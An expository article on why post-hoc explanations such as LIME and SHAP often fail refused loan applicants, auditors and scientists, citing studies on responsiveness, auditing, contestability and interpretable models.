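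One proposal is to rank features by responsiveness, the share of permitted changes to a feature that would lead to approval. Changes that a person can't make, such as choosing their age, are not permitted. For example, an applicant with three loans would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0. This amounts to querying the model directly, one feature at a time, which keeps the number of queries manageable.

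The experiments used three public lending datasets: HELOC (5,842 people), German (1,000) and Give Me Credit (120,268). For each refused applicant, LIME and SHAP listed four features, the number that the US consumer finance regulator recommends. The table shows how often none of the four could change the outcome by itself.

| Dataset and model | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | LIME lists with no useful feature | SHAP lists with no useful feature |
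|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 25.3% | 93.2% | 82.3% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| German, boosted trees | 68.2% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% |
| Give Me Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 41.8% | 43.3% |

Some of these failures are unavoidable. In the first row, 59% of refused applicants could not succeed by changing any single feature, so no list could have helped them. Among the 41% who could, SHAP named a useful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. For logistic regression on the German data, SHAP did not name a useful feature for anyone, although almost three quarters of the refused applicants could have succeeded by changing a single feature.

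Removing features that nobody can change is a partial remedy. It lowers SHAP's failure rate for logistic regression from 100% to 65% on the German data, but only from 77% to 70% on HELOC. Even when a feature can be changed, changing it may not be enough to move a particular applicant over the threshold.

Attributions can fail even for logistic regression, whose score is a simple function of a weighted sum, the kind of model they describe best. SHAP can divide up such a score correctly and still not help an applicant who wants to know which permitted changes would reach the pass mark, because its calculation includes neither the pass mark nor which changes are permitted.

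Naming a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant if the explanation doesn't say which way to change it and by how much. Using boosted trees with continuous features on the Give Me Credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that worked in the expected direction and kept working beyond some threshold. A lender should therefore state a target value and check it by querying the model.

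For some applicants, no permitted change leads to approval. This was true of 22% of refused applicants under logistic regression on HELOC, and of 53% under boosted trees. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation in such cases and notifying developers or regulators. Withholding it keeps applicants from pursuing an approval they cannot get, but these applicants also have more reason to contest the decision. The lender should at least tell them that no change would help and disclose the data it used.

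### Testing whether an explanation improves decisions

Responsiveness scores measure success at one task. Guo and colleagues extend the idea to any decision with a measurable payoff. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which adding explanations to AI assistance did not significantly improve decisions. They recommend checking in advance whether an explanation could help.

They first find the most that anyone could gain from the available information by comparing an ideal decision-maker who sees it with one who knows only the base rates. They then measure how much of this gain people miss when deciding without the explanation. Finally, they give people the explanation and measure its effect on their decisions.

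In one biopsy example, the payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. In hospital data, ideal use of the patient's information raised the expected payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from using base rates alone. Showing a similar past patient conveyed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but each explanation by itself fell far short of 0.12.

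The first step gives a loose upper bound, since a real doctor already sees the patient's information and knows more than the base rates. The second step is more relevant to choosing an explanation, because if doctors already capture nearly all of the 0.12, a better explanation can add little. For applicants, the equivalent test would compare how many succeed at their next application after receiving different explanations.

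### Checking the explanations that a bank gives out

A regulator may want to know whether a bank's explanations match its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives a set of inputs with the decision and local explanation for each. The auditor tries to estimate how often the explanations disagree with the model in the regions they are meant to cover. This is possible if the regions are reasonably large, but not if they are too small.

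Suppose that an explanation given to one applicant covers everyone who differs from that applicant by at most 0.05 in each feature, and that features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With two features, the region holds 1% of applicants, so a million records include about 10,000 against which to check the explanation. With ten features, it holds one applicant in 10 billion. The million records almost certainly include nobody else in the region, so no record would contradict the explanation even if the bank had invented it.

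Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing of this kind is impossible in typical high-dimensional applications. They assume the auditor sees only the decisions and explanations supplied. An auditor who can query the model can create inputs inside the region and compare the model's outputs with the explanation, which is how the search for trust regions works. Regulators should therefore ask for query access rather than more explanations, and for assurance that the model they query is the one in use.

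Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that a provider could pass such an audit, with explanations that match the model locally, and still mislead in some other way. For example, it could list features that are accurate but useless to the applicant.

### Contesting a decision

Someone who thinks they were wrongly refused needs evidence of an error in their own case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanations do not provide this. The paper considers people who combine an explanation with a sensible rule of thumb, such as "nearly identical applicants should get the same decision".

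Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would approve someone almost identical to the applicant. If the rule of thumb holds, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's approval rather than the applicant's refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby, and they reach similar conclusions for anchors and LIME. The rule of thumb can also be wrong. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

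Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is an error in the data. If the bank recorded savings of −1.5 for the applicant at (2, 1), the model would give a score of 0.25 and a refusal. Correcting the record raises the score to 1.5. To use this evidence, the applicant needs to see the recorded values and query the model with the correct ones, which they call what-if access. This argument assumes that the model is correct, which the bank can hardly dispute.

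Their second kind of evidence comes from retraining the model with equally defensible choices, such as a different random seed. If 70 of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve, either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so one of these models picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

That percentage describes the process that picked the model, not whether the refusal was correct. If refusal is the correct decision, it is correct however many other models give a different result. But the different results show that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a reason for a person to review the case.

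The third kind is information the model did not use. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and handwritten notes, even if a detector classified the final text correctly on the features it uses. No explanation of the detector would contain this evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a meaningful challenge also requires legal safeguards. If a human official makes the final decision, the person affected also needs to know how the official used the model's recommendation.

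### Debugging and exploration

The standards can be lower when a wrong conclusion does little harm. A developer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark can look at a gradient or SHAP picture, see that the corner of the image stands out, and then erase the watermark and run the model again. The evidence comes from that second run, since the explanation only helped the developer decide what to test, and a false lead would have wasted a few minutes. Günther and colleagues accept this use even where an explanation is uninformative by their definition.

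The argument depends on the follow-up test and on the explanation giving the developer better leads than choosing features at random would. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, every method they tried on image data performed close to guessing at finding the pixels that affect a prediction. A team can measure this for its own models by recording how many leads a direct test confirms.

An accurate explanation of a model can also mislead scientists who use it to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model predict it. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its gradient, (1, −1), is correct for f, but x₂ by itself carries no information about the signal. A scientist who used the gradient to look for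 causes of a disease, say, could mistake x₂ for one.

Retraining can also change what an explanation highlights. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of 0.52 between the attributions of models that differed in their random seed. The paper relates this variation to implementation invariance, but networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so the variation may not be the attribution method's fault. In either case, a researcher should not announce a discovery from one trained model.

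### Choosing a simpler model

Explanations of a complicated model may be the wrong tool when people must rely on them. Günther and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be misleading and often wrong. The alternative is an interpretable model, which people can read directly. If a bank publishes a scorecard with ten weights, applicants can calculate the effect of any change themselves without trusting a separate explanation.

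Post-hoc methods are attractive mainly because they work with any model, so developers need not give up accuracy. That benefit is sometimes small. Neural networks were barely more accurate than logistic regression on Han and colleagues' credit data, but an additive model did much worse than the original model on Enouen and Liu's bird photographs. For tabular data in lending, it makes sense to start with the simple model and ask for evidence that a complicated one is enough of an improvement to justify the loss of transparency.

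A simple model does not guarantee that refused applicants have a route to approval. Cheon and colleagues found that on the HELOC dataset, logistic regression left fewer refused applicants without a route than boosted trees did. On the Give Me Credit dataset, logistic regression left 16% without one, compared with 12% for boosted trees and only 0.2% for a random forest. A bank that wants to offer refused applicants a route to approval should measure the share without one for each model it considers, alongside accuracy.
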